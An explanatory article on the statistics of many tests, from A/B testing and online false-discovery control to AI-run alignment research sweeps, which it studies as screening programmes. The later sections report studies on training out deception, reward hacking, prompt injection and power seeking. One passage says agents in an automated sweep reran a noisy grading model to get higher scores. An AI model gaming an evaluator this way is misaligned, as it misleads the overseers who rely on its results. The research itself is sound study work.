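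Suppose a company tests 250 changes. Twenty of them each raise conversion by 0.3%, and the others do nothing. These numbers are close to those of Airbnb's search team, which ran 250 experiments in 18 months and improved conversion by 6% in total. The company launches every significant improvement at the 0.05 threshold:

| | 80% power | 20% power |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvements launched | 16 | 4 |
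| Useless changes launched | about 6 | about 6 |
| Sum of the reported lifts | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| True total lift | 4.8% | 1.2% |

A test with 20% power needs about a sixth of the traffic of a test with 80% power. At the lower power, the company loses three quarters of its real gain, but the reported gain hardly changes, because the few real wins look more than twice as large as they are and the false wins look larger too.

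*Rewarding Noise* (2026) says that when a company rewards teams for measured impact, teams can raise their expected reward by running many imprecise tests and launching whatever looks good. It also says that AI may make this problem worse by lowering the cost of each test.

A company can measure the real combined effect of its launches with a holdout group, a small random share of users who stay on the old version for months while everyone else gets each new launch. At the end, the company compares the two groups. It reports the difference whether it is good or bad, so selection doesn't inflate it.

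To detect a combined lift of 3% on a conversion rate of 5%, with 80% power, a company needs about 175,000 people in the holdout group, or about 3.5 million users in total if it holds out 5% of them. The people in the holdout group also miss the improvements, and engineers have to keep the old code working. The company can't tell from the result which launches were useless.

When the holdout shows a much smaller gain than the sum of the wins, interactions between the changes are rarely the explanation, according to Eppo, which sells experimentation software. This fits Microsoft's search for interactions, which found almost none.

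Companies that can't run a holdout can correct each estimate using past tests, as Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) explain in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*. The simplest version assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution, so the best estimate for a new test lies between the distribution's average and the measured effect. If the true effects in past tests average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%, and the new test's standard error is also 0.1%, the best estimate for a measured lift of 0.3% is 0.15%.

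*Overcoming the winner's curse*, a paper from Amazon, proves that these corrected estimates are unbiased after the company selects its winners, provided that the assumptions about past effects are right. If the company's ideas have become worse over time, the correction will be too small.

### The case for many small tests

For a company that wants the largest total gain, finding the best ideas matters more than avoiding false wins, and strict multiple-testing rules can make those ideas harder to find.

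Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2020) argue in *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* that the best testing strategy depends on how effects are distributed across ideas. The distribution has fat tails if rare ideas are far better than typical ones. If the tails are fat enough, a company should test many ideas on few users each, because a very large effect shows up even in a small test. If most of the gain comes from ordinary improvements, it should run a few large tests.

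Suppose a company has 2 million users and a conversion rate of 5%. It can run 4 tests with 500,000 users each or 100 tests with 20,000 each, and it launches every significant improvement. Ideas that don't work lower conversion by 0.5%. The expected total gain depends on how good the working ideas are:

| | 4 large tests | 100 small tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 idea in 10 works and raises conversion by 2% | 0.28% | 0.09% |
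| 1 idea in 100 works and raises conversion by 20% | 0.8% | about 16% |

In the first row, the small tests have little power, and the harm from about two bad launches cancels most of the benefit. In the second row, the company still launches about two bad changes, but it has an 87% chance of finding the one excellent idea. With four large tests, it would probably not test that idea at all.

The second row is extreme, since hardly any real change raises conversion by 20%. But the distribution of effects can have fat tails even when the effects are small. Effects at Bing rarely exceed 0.3%, yet Azevedo and colleagues estimated that their distribution has very fat tails, because the best ideas are so much better than the typical ones.

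Other researchers have derived even looser rules. Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs*, find that if tests cost nothing, firms should test many more ideas, give each one fewer users and relax the 0.05 threshold. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) found that the best one-sided threshold for a single eBay test was 0.45, which means launching almost anything with a positive estimate. That makes sense if launching a useless change costs nothing and a change with a slightly positive estimate is more likely to help than to harm.

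The eBay analysis also gives a reason to keep the usual threshold. Teams often modify a failed feature and test it again, and each attempt is another chance of a false win. Dividing 0.45 by nine attempts gives 0.05, and 99% of eBay's features had nine or fewer attempts.

How strict a company should be therefore depends on how much harm a false win does. Each useless feature adds code that engineers have to maintain, and a false win can lead a team to build more features on the same mistaken idea. These harms are hard to measure and easy to leave out of a model. A company with more good ideas than traffic to test them also loses more by running long tests than one with few ideas left to try. Running small tests and then retesting the winners captures much of the benefit of both approaches, because the small tests find the rare large effects and the retests remove most of the false wins.

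Companies can compare launch rules on their own past tests, but adding up the lifts of the changes each rule would have launched favours rules that pick up noise. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) points out that this bias remains no matter how many experiments a company has, if each is limited in size. One solution is to randomly split each past test's users in half, apply the rule to the first half and measure the chosen changes on the second.

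## How are errors controlled when results are watched live and tests never end?

The error rates so far assume that an experimenter decides in advance how many visitors to collect, waits for them all, and looks at the result once. But online dashboards update all day, so experimenters can stop a test as soon as it looks good, which raises its false positive rate. A company that keeps starting new tests has a separate problem. Procedures such as Benjamini-Hochberg need the complete list of p-values, but the company must act on today's result before it has next month's.

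### Checking one test again and again

Suppose the sign-up company tests a new button that has no effect on sign-ups. It plans to run the test for two weeks, but checks the p-value every day and stops the first time it is below 0.05. The chance that it declares a difference is about 22%, compared with 5% if it checks only once, at the end. Fourteen independent checks would give 51%, but each daily check reuses the data from earlier days, so the chance of an error grows more slowly. Half of the false results favour the new button. If 10% of the company's ideas work, about half of its wins will be false, compared with 22% if it checks only once.

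More frequent checks raise the false positive rate. Miller (2010), in *How Not To Run an A/B Test*, calculated a rate of 26.1% for someone who checks after every observation and stops after 150. Optimizely gives a rate of 50% by 1,000 observations for a test with a 10% significance threshold. If the test has no limit on its length, a false positive is certain eventually.

Looking at results early does no harm if it doesn't affect when the test stops. Miller advised fixing the sample size in advance and sticking to it. An experimenter who wants to stop early can use a stricter threshold at every look. Ten early looks and a final one, each at a threshold of 0.01, give an overall false positive rate of about 5%.

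### Do experimenters really stop on a good result?

*p-Hacking in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) examined 2,101 experiments that customers ran on Optimizely in 2014, before the platform changed its statistics. The data included each experiment's results for every day it ran, which showed what the customer saw before ending it. The dashboard labelled a new version a winner when it reached 90% confidence. Experiments just below and just above that level are nearly identical, so if customers end those just above it much more often, the label is probably the reason.

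About 73% of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90% confidence. Early stopping raised the false discovery rate among these tests from 33% to 40%. Most of the false discoveries would have happened anyway, because about 75% of the changes had no effect and the threshold was lenient. Berman and colleagues estimate that a false discovery loses a company 1.95% in lift, assuming it stops looking for a better version once it thinks it has found one.

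These estimates depend on the analysis. An earlier draft, *p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing*, gave 57% instead of 73%, and that figure covered only experimenters whose tests came near 90% confidence. The study also measured clicks anywhere on the page, the platform's default goal, without knowing whether customers cared about it. That probably hid some early stopping, since a customer watching sales would have reacted to a different number. Pekelis helped design the method that Optimizely adopted to solve the problem.

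*An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* (Miller and Hosanagar, 2025) examined the final p-values of 2,270 experiments by 242 firms. If experimenters stop when they reach significance, too many p-values should fall just inside the threshold. The paper found essentially no sign of p-hacking, as did the 2020 analysis of online retailers that it follows, which used a different platform. Simulations showed that the method would have detected even a modest amount.

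Both studies' findings may hold for their own platforms. Berman and colleagues point out that an outside agency has an incentive to report wins to its client, whereas a retailer that launches a useless change on its own site bears the loss itself. The 73% figure is good evidence that a "winner" label can make people stop a test, but not that most A/B testers do this.

### A p-value that stays valid

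A p-value that stays valid however often experimenters check it is a better solution than telling them not to look. Under the definition in *Always Valid Inference*, if a change has no effect, the probability that its p-value is at or below 0.05 when the experimenter stops must be at most 5%, whatever their reason for stopping. The same must hold for every other threshold.

The method that Optimizely adopted is the mixture sequential probability ratio test, or mSPRT. It works as follows:

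1. Pick one possible effect, such as a gain of 1 percentage point. Calculate how many times more probable the data so far would be with that effect than with no effect. This is the likelihood ratio.
2. Do the same for every possible effect and take a weighted average, giving more weight to effects of a plausible size.
3. Declare a result if the average ratio ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a threshold of 0.05.

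A ratio of 20 works as the threshold because, if the button does nothing, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with £1 and makes only fair bets. If such gamblers go home on reaching £20, they still end with £1 on average, so at most one in twenty can ever reach £20. Checking the ratio more often doesn't change this limit. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the highest ratio so far.

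If the plausible effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, the average ratio has a simple formula:

ratio = √(V / (V + τ²)) × exp(d²τ² / (2V(V + τ²)))

Here d is the measured difference and V is the square of its standard error. The original sign-up test had a difference of 1.02 points and a standard error of 0.43 points. With τ at 1 point, the ratio is 4.1, so the always-valid p-value is about 0.25, or lower if the ratio was higher earlier in the test. The ordinary p-value was 0.019. If the difference stayed at 1.02 points, the ratio would reach 20 after about 16,700 visitors per page.

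The choice of τ affects how long a test takes, but not its false positive rate. In simulations in *Always Valid Inference*, setting τ wrong by a factor of 10 made tests less than 5% longer on average.

### What continuous monitoring costs

With 10,000 visitors per page, the mixture sequential probability ratio test (mSPRT) requires a difference of about 3.05 standard errors to declare a result significant, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary test. A large effect can meet this requirement early, which saves the company time. If the effect is small or absent, the test usually runs to its planned end, where the stricter requirement makes it less powerful than an ordinary test.

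*Always Valid Inference* compares the mSPRT with ordinary fixed-sample tests on more than 40,000 past experiments. The mSPRT sometimes finished sooner but could need two or three times the sample. That comparison favours the ordinary test, because its sample size was calculated from the effect each experiment turned out to show, which nobody knows beforehand. When the assumed effect was wrong by 30% or 50%, the mSPRT typically finished much sooner. An ordinary test planned for half the true effect collects four times as many visitors as it needs, while the mSPRT can stop early.

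Spotify says that always-valid methods can require 50% more users. Calculators often overstate the required sample because they count only the chance of crossing the significance boundary at the end of the test and ignore the chances of crossing it earlier. For the sign-up test, this nearly doubles the calculated sample. Schultzberg (2026), in *A closed-form sample size correction for always-valid inference with optional stopping*, gives a formula that replaces the usual simulations. According to a companion article, *Accurate Sample Size for Always-Valid Inference*, existing calculators probably make companies run tests longer than necessary.

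A company that knows roughly how many users a test will get can use a cheaper method. A group sequential test, which comes from clinical trials, divides the 5% error allowance among several looks. A common schedule for five equally spaced looks uses these thresholds:

| Share of planned visitors | p-value needed to stop |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.000005 |
| 40% | 0.0013 |
| 60% | 0.0084 |
| 80% | 0.023 |
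| 100% | 0.041 |

Only a very large effect will stop the test early, but the final threshold is close to 0.05, so the test needs about 3% more visitors than one with a single look. Spotify plans one look for each day of the test.

Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* compares the group sequential test with the mSPRT in simulated experiments of 1,000 users each. An ordinary test that checked the results once would have had about 94% power. The group sequential test had 89% to 93% when the planned number of users was correct, and the mSPRT had 67% to 77%. The group sequential test's false positive rate rose to 7% or 8% when an experiment collected more users than planned. The test is also impractical for data that arrive continuously, because its thresholds become hard to compute beyond a few hundred looks. The mSPRT does not have these problems.

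Both methods can fail if the data don't have the structure they assume. The same person may visit many times during a test, and according to Spotify's *Sequential Testing*, standard corrections that treat those visits as independent fail without any visible sign.

Seven of the nine commercial platforms in Spotify's May 2026 comparison offer an always-valid method. VWO offers a Bayesian one, and PostHog offers none. Netflix and Uber have also used or extended the mSPRT. Some platforms use sequential tests mainly to catch harm early. GrowthBook and LaunchDarkly can automatically undo a launch when a guardrail metric gets worse, and Spotify monitors guardrails this way even when the main result is analyzed only once, at the end.

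### Does Bayesian testing avoid the problem?

Miller's 2010 article recommended Bayesian designs as a way to stop at any time and still draw valid conclusions. Vendors often repeat this claim. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which is how likely effects of each size are before the test, and updates it with the data. The updated probabilities don't depend on why the experimenter stopped. But a correct update from a poor prior can still lead to many false wins.

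Spotify argued in 2026 that the default Bayesian setting on most platforms has this weakness. It uses a flat prior, which treats every effect size as equally likely, and stops the test when the probability that the new version is better passes a threshold such as 95%. With a flat prior, that probability equals 1 minus the one-sided p-value, so stopping on it produces the same false positives as ordinary peeking.

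A Bayesian test can control false positives if it stops on the Bayes factor, the ratio of how well the data fit "some effect" to how well they fit "no effect". This test is the same as the mSPRT, with the mixing weights as the prior. A company can also limit its FDR without a separate correction for multiple metrics, but only with a prior fitted to its own past experiments, sometimes more than 200 of them. Spotify decided that maintaining such a prior isn't worth the effort. In its simulations, a prior fitted only to past winners, or to a mixture of different testing programmes, made the effect estimates worse.

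### Deciding on tests one at a time

Always-valid p-values solve the problem within each test, but a company that runs tests indefinitely may also want to control the FDR across all of them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can't do this while results are still coming in. It accepted four of the ten page changes in the earlier example, including the larger button. Suppose the company launches all four and then runs an eleventh test, which gives a p-value of 0.5. With eleven tests, the limit for rank 4 falls from 0.020 to 0.018, and the button's 0.019 no longer passes. The change at rank 3 fails too, so two changes that the company has already launched no longer count as discoveries.

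A simple way to make final decisions one at a time is to give each test a share of a fixed error allowance. Javanmard and Montanari (2016), in *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, describe a version in which the threshold halves with every test. This controls the family-wise error rate over any number of tests, but with a total allowance of 0.05, the threshold falls to about 0.00005 by the tenth test, so later discoveries become almost impossible.

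In 2008, Foster and Stine proposed a way around this called alpha-investing. The experimenter starts with a budget of permitted error. Each test that finds nothing uses up some of the budget, and each discovery adds some back. If a company keeps making discoveries, it can keep testing without its thresholds shrinking toward zero.

Javanmard and Montanari's version is LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery". The threshold for test t is

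α(t) = γ(t) × w₀ + b₀ × (sum of γ(t − s) over all earlier discoveries s)

Here w₀ is the starting budget and b₀ is the reward for a discovery, and their sum can't exceed the target FDR. The weights γ(1), γ(2) and so on must never increase and add up to 1. Each discovery adds b₀ to the budget, and later tests gradually spend it.

### Eight tests by hand

Suppose the company wants an FDR of 5% and sets both w₀ and b₀ to 0.025. If the weights are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, LORD reduces to an easy rule: spend half of the remaining budget on each test, and add 0.025 after each discovery. Eight of the page changes now arrive one at a time, with the larger button third:

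| Test | Budget | Threshold | p-value | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0125 | 0.21 | no |
| 2 | 0.0125 | 0.0063 | 0.004 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0313 | 0.0156 | 0.019 | no |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0078 | 0.38 | no |
| 5 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | 0.001 | yes |
| 6 | 0.0289 | 0.0145 | 0.017 | no |
| 7 | 0.0145 | 0.0072 | 0.044 | no |
| 8 | 0.0072 | 0.0036 | 0.032 | no |

After test 2, for example, the budget is 0.0125 − 0.0063 + 0.025 = 0.0313 (the table rounds to four decimal places). LORD makes two discoveries, compared with six for a fixed threshold of 0.05 and four for Benjamini-Hochberg applied to all eight p-values at once.

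The rule controls the FDR by limiting the sum of the thresholds. Each threshold is the chance of a false positive if that change does nothing, so the expected number of false positives is at most that sum. The rule keeps the sum at or below 0.025 plus 0.025 per discovery, which is at most 5% of the number of discoveries once there is at least one. Here the sum is about 0.071, or 3.6% of the two discoveries.

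The order of the tests strongly affects which changes pass. If the p-values had arrived in the order 0.001, 0.004, 0.019 and 0.017, the thresholds would have been 0.0125, 0.0188, 0.0219 and 0.0234, and all four changes would have passed. Javanmard and Montanari found that online rules can beat methods that use all the p-values at once, if real effects are rare and the experimenter tests the most promising ideas first.

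Halving the budget each time makes the arithmetic easy, but the budget runs down quickly after a few failures. The weights that Javanmard and Montanari used decrease much more slowly, but they start low. In an example in Sargsyan's paper that uses those weights, the threshold for the first test is only 0.00027.

### When the guarantee holds

The most important condition is that each p-value must be valid given all earlier results. If a change does nothing, the chance, given those results, that its p-value falls at or below its threshold must not exceed that threshold. Javanmard and Montanari's proof assumes that the p-values of changes that do nothing are independent of each other and of all other p-values.

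A/B tests meet this condition fairly easily if each has its own random split and new visitors. But suppose phone users in test 5 happened to sign up more often with the new page. The company notices this and runs test 6 on phone users, using the data from test 5. The p-value will be small because the company chose the hypothesis after seeing the result, and LORD cannot correct for this. The same thing can happen when AI agents reuse one set of evaluation data.

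For dependent p-values, Javanmard and Montanari give a modified rule that still controls the FDR but shrinks the thresholds as the total number of tests grows. They also describe an earlier proposal for shared genetic databases, in which anyone testing a new hypothesis must add new samples. This controls the family-wise error rate without making later tests less powerful, provided the new samples match the old ones in quality and come from the same population.

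The company also has to fix each threshold before seeing the p-value and count every test, including those it abandons. Sargsyan built software for automated research that can't run a test without updating the budget. In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, its LORD rule kept the FDR near 1%, compared with 41% when every test used a threshold of 0.05. The target was 5%, so LORD was stricter than necessary and probably missed some real effects.

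Even when every condition holds, a team could earn budget by running tests that are sure to give significant results, then spend it on doubtful ideas. The overall FDR would stay below 5%, but most of the discoveries from the doubtful ideas could be false.

### What platforms use

Optimizely's Stats Engine, launched in January 2015, combines the mSPRT with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The mSPRT produces an always-valid p-value for each metric of each new version. Benjamini-Hochberg then adjusts these p-values together, and the dashboard displays significance as 1 minus the adjusted value. A customer who sets the threshold at 90% should have an FDR of about 10% whenever they look.

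The usual Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee can weaken when a customer watches several metrics to decide when to stop a test, even if each p-value is always valid. *Always Valid Inference* proves that the guarantee still holds under some natural stopping rules, such as waiting until a chosen number of metrics are significant, and that a stricter form of the procedure keeps it under all stopping rules. Optimizely warns that the correction doesn't hold when customers break results down by segment, such as country or device.

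The company's claim that "all experiments are adequately powered" is true only for customers willing to wait. The mSPRT will eventually detect any real effect if the test never ends, but a test that stops after two weeks can easily miss a small one.

Stats Engine corrects for the metrics and versions within one experiment, not for a customer's whole series of experiments, so it doesn't use online FDR control. Spotify's comparison of multiple-testing corrections lists no online FDR method for the other eight platforms either. The comparison relies on vendors' public documentation and doesn't cover the in-house systems of companies such as Microsoft, Google and Netflix.

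Online FDR control is awkward for a company with many teams. LORD sets a test's threshold from the results of earlier tests, but with hundreds of tests overlapping, most of the recent ones won't have finished. A team also needs to know its threshold to calculate how many users it needs, and that threshold would depend on other teams' unrelated tests, as it would with a company-wide Bonferroni correction.

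*Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) describes onlineFDR, an R package that implements these methods. The package is available through Bioconductor, a collection of tools for analysing biological data.

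## What does an AI-run alignment research sweep consist of, seen as a set of tests?

Two studies from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, are useful examples of AI-run sweeps. In the larger one, published in August 2026, Chen and colleagues had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small language models. These models had between 2 and 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so they were quick to retrain.

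### How one sweep worked

Each of the ten alignment failures had its own sweep, which went as follows:

1. Four "librarian" agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of existing methods.
2. Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and the leaderboard, chose an idea, and wrote a short paper describing the method before it had any results.
3. Another AI, the monitor, read the method's code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model.
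4. The agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model, and the score and code went to all five agents.
6. The agent started a fresh session, with notes on what it had already tried, and proposed another method.

A sweep ended after 48 hours, or earlier if the scores stopped rising. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for the study's human researchers.

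### How a method gets its score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. Each sweep had three to five hill-climbing benchmarks, whose names and scores the agents saw, though not the test items. The score for one benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

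Here is an example with three benchmarks for deception, each measuring the share of honest answers:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| C | 40% | 52% | 20% |

The method's overall score is the geometric mean of the three, the cube root of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2, or 43%. An ordinary average would be 50%. If benchmark C had stayed at 40%, the overall score would be zero however well the method did on A and B, so agents have to improve every benchmark.

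A method must also pass a capability filter, which checks general knowledge, maths and instruction-following on 200 to 300 items each. The filter rejects a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on at least one of these lies entirely below the untrained model's. This is a harm test, like those A/B testing platforms run on guardrail metrics. It is lenient because, with so few items, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points passes. The winning methods lowered the instruction-following score in all ten sweeps, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues accept that the filter rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

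Each failure also had a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen one in simulated conversations and on larger models. The headline percentages below come from the hill-climbing benchmarks, whose scores the agents were trying to raise.

### From 26% to 96%

| Alignment failure | What the model does | Methods | Gap closed by the winner |
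|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | pursues a proxy for the goal instead of what the user wants | 44 | 96% |
| Deception | says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 163 | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing | 151 | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | complies with a harmful request in disguise | 152 | 67% |
| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 170 | 60% |
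| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 209 | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage | 162 | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 200 | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 188 | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 221 | 26% |

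These percentages can't be used to rank how easy the failures are to fix, because each sweep had its own benchmarks and several used different target models. More attempts didn't guarantee a better result, since the sycophancy sweep had the most methods and the lowest score, while the reward-hacking sweep had the fewest and the highest. On average, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of a sweep.

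The winner's curse inflates these results, since each is the best of many noisy scores, typically about 150. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be roughly 8 points too high on average. The bias is smaller when the methods differ in quality. The bias can't explain a rise from zero to 82%, but it could easily explain a lead of a few points over the second-best method.

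The bias matters more in the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 AI safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each, and tested every idea by training the target model with three random seeds. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea that passed the capability filter scored above zero. This is weaker evidence against the human ideas than it may seem, because an idea scores zero if even one benchmark fails to improve.

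Chen and colleagues don't treat the agents' and humans' results as directly comparable, because the agents had about 150 attempts per failure and the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. According to a summary from Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and the humans closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the best methods from several sweeps, while the 20% is the average of six researchers' ideas. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea, according to the same summary.

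The study also included sweeps on larger models. In two, twelve agents worked for a week on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. In another, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After 60 hours, its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

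### A weak teacher and a strong student

The earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), examined how people might supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. A small model stands in for the human supervisors and a larger one for the more capable AI. In the main task, the small model, or teacher, labels the reply in each pair of chatbot replies that it predicts people would prefer. Some of its labels are wrong. The larger model, or student, learns from these labels, and the research problem is to find a training method that makes the student better than its teacher.

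The score is called the performance gap recovered. If the teacher picks the right reply 60% of the time, and the student would reach 80% after training on correct labels, then a student that reaches 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap. A student no better than its teacher scores 0.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of their team spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best score of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then each started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. They worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

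The agents could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and get back a score. By the definitions used here, the test data was a hill-climbing benchmark, because the agents could see their scores and try to raise them. Wen and colleagues call the data held-out because the agents never had the correct labels, but they also say that unlimited submissions in effect turned the test set into a validation set, meaning data for choosing between methods. The score of 0.97 therefore also benefits from selection.

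### Three kinds of test

| | Genome-wide study | A/B testing | AI-run sweep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | one DNA variant and one trait | one change to a product | one scored method |
| What is sampled | people | visitors, whom the platform assigns at random | benchmark items, training seeds, model answers and judges' grades |
| Null hypothesis | the variant has no association with the trait | the change makes no difference | the method is no better than no training, or no better than the current leader |
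| Number of tests | about a million independent tests per scan | up to about 100,000 a year at one company | 44 to 221 per sweep in the August study |
| Who counts them | the field, once, for the whole genome | the platform, but usually not as one family | the scoring software, while the agents decide how many to submit |
| Independence | neighbouring variants are correlated, and every test uses the same people | high, because each test has its own random split | low, because methods share test items, code and ideas |
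| Decision | which regions to study further | whether to launch the change | which method to adopt, or which ones to pass to human researchers |

Unlike a genetic variant, which exists before anyone tests it and is the same in every study, a method in a sweep is a recipe that an agent has just written, covering the training data, objective and settings. Following the same recipe twice gives two slightly different models. In the August study, agents submitted one trained model per attempt, so each score describes one model, although people want to draw conclusions about the recipe.

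### Where the noise comes from

In genetics and A/B testing, most of the random error comes from which people end up in the sample or in each group, and recruiting more people reduces it. A sweep has several sources of random error, and more data reduces only some of them.

Benchmark items are the most familiar source of noise. The August benchmarks had about 200 items on average and at least 25. If a model answers honestly half the time, its score would have a standard error of 3.5 points on 200 items and 10 points on 25. Because the overall score is a geometric mean, errors on the lowest-scoring benchmark affect it more. In the deception example, if the result on benchmark C is one standard error too high or too low, the overall score is 47% or 38% instead of 43%. A one-standard-error change on benchmark A moves the overall score only to 44% or 42%.

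The 200 questions stay the same throughout a sweep, so a method that happens to suit them keeps its advantage every time an agent submits it.

Training seeds are random numbers that determine things like the order of the training examples. Changing the seed changes the trained model, and a larger benchmark doesn't reduce this variation. For example, if seeds added an error of 4 points to a score and benchmark items added 3.5, the combined error would be 5.3 points. Ten times as many items would reduce it only to about 4.2. Averaging over several seeds would reduce the error from seeds, but each seed needs another training run.

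Judges are a third source. Some benchmarks have a fixed marking rule, but others use a language model to grade free-form answers, and it may grade the same answer differently each time. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes sweeps at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, in which four to six Claude agents work for about 16 hours and submit a couple of hundred results. In one sweep, a language model graded blog posts. The agents concluded that its grades were noisy and began rerunning in the hope of a higher one. A judge can also be consistently wrong, for instance by marking evasive answers as honest. More items or repeated grading won't remove this kind of error, which acts like confounding in genetics.

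Finally, the search is random, since agents given the same instructions will try different ideas. In their sycophancy experiments, Chen and colleagues removed parts of their system one at a time to see which ones mattered. The final scores differed by about six to nine points, but repeats of the same set-up varied by more than that. Chen and colleagues call the results suggestive.

### What would the null hypothesis be?

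Chen and colleagues rank methods by score, not by p-value, so the null hypothesis in the table is an interpretation. Two null hypotheses are reasonable, and they lead to very different tests.

One possible null hypothesis is that the method does nothing. The best methods' results easily reject it. A rise from 50% to 90% on 200 items, as on benchmark A, is nearly 10 standard errors, far beyond the 5.45 that genome-wide significance requires. Most DNA variants have no detectable effect on a given trait, and most A/B tests try changes that do little, but half an hour of training aimed directly at a behaviour will often change it. Correcting for 150 tests of this null hypothesis would therefore remove few of the leading methods.

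The other choice of null hypothesis is that the leading method is no better than the next one, which is much harder to reject. If the runner-up scores 88% on benchmark A, the two-point gap is only about 0.6 standard errors. Detecting a true difference of that size with 80% power would take about 3,900 items per method if each method had separate items. Testing both methods on the same items would take fewer if they tend to fail the same ones, but probably still far more than 200. A sweep like this can show that many of its methods work on the benchmark without being able to show which is best.

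### How many tests were there?

Even for the August study, the number of tests depends on what is counted. The text gives 1,601 methods for the ten main sweeps, but the counts for the individual sweeps add up to 1,660. Three other teams each optimised methods for one jailbreak benchmark and scored 453 methods in total, and the two week-long sweeps scored 567 trained models. That makes more than 2,600 scored methods, excluding the 30 further sweeps that started from human ideas.

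The natural family of tests for the claim that one method reduces deception is the 163 methods in the deception sweep, but for a claim about the best result anywhere in the study, it would be the whole study. This choice affects the winner's curse only modestly. In the rough calculation above, the best of 1,000 methods would score about 10 points too high, compared with 8 for the best of 150.

The larger difference from genetics is that nobody can fix the number of tests in advance. The threshold of 5×10⁻⁸ is based on a property of the human genome, which stays the same however much research a team does. Agents can always submit another method, and in the April study nothing limited how many they submitted. A sweep is more like a company's unending series of A/B tests, except that all the tests use the same data.

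### Are the tests independent?

The methods in a sweep are correlated because they are tested on the same benchmark items, the agents read one another's results and extend one another's code, and many methods use the same technique. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Later methods also depend on earlier scores, which is adaptive reuse and needs separate treatment.

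The third reason is that all the agents are copies of one model. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that AI agents doing research will make correlated errors because they share weights, training processes and data. They also argue that a safety assessment that ignores this correlation can fail even if no single piece of evidence is wrong.

Correlation between tests makes the effective number of tests smaller than the number of submissions, as it does with neighbouring DNA variants. But it also makes agreement between methods weaker evidence. If a benchmark rewards vague answers, a hundred variations on one technique may all do well on it just because their answers are vague.

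### What happens to the winner?

Chen and colleagues see their sweeps mainly as a source of promising methods for human researchers to refine. A sweep used this way is a screening stage, like a genome-wide scan, so controlling the false discovery rate is sensible.

The work on Claude Opus 4.8 is closer to an A/B test, because the sweep's output was one set of training data that could go straight into a production model. But a useless button does a web company little harm, while a developer that wrongly believes a method has removed deception may release a deceptive model and stop looking for the problem. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that whole programmes of automated research could similarly convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

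## Which practices carry over to AI-run sweeps?

Most of the practices that genetics and the web industry adopted would also work in an AI-run sweep, but some require much more effort than others. Finalizing a method's description before anyone sees its score takes almost no effort, whereas a good test for lost capability can require thousands of extra test items.

### Correcting for the number of methods

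Suppose agents submit 150 methods that do nothing, and each gets an independent score on a benchmark of 500 pass/fail items. If the untrained model passes half of the items, each score has a standard error of 2.2 points. The best method will score about 56% on average. About four will score above 54.4%, which is significantly better than 50% at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Bonferroni's correction for 150 tests lowers the threshold to 0.00033 and raises the required score to 58%. The chance that at least one useless method passes then falls from 98% to about 2.5%.

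Correcting for multiple tests means the sweep needs a larger sample. With 500 items, a single test has 80% power to detect a method whose true pass rate is 56.3%. Keeping that power after the correction takes about 1,250 items, or 2.5 times as many. If much of the noise comes from training seeds, the sweep also needs 2.5 times as many training runs, which usually cost more than extra items.

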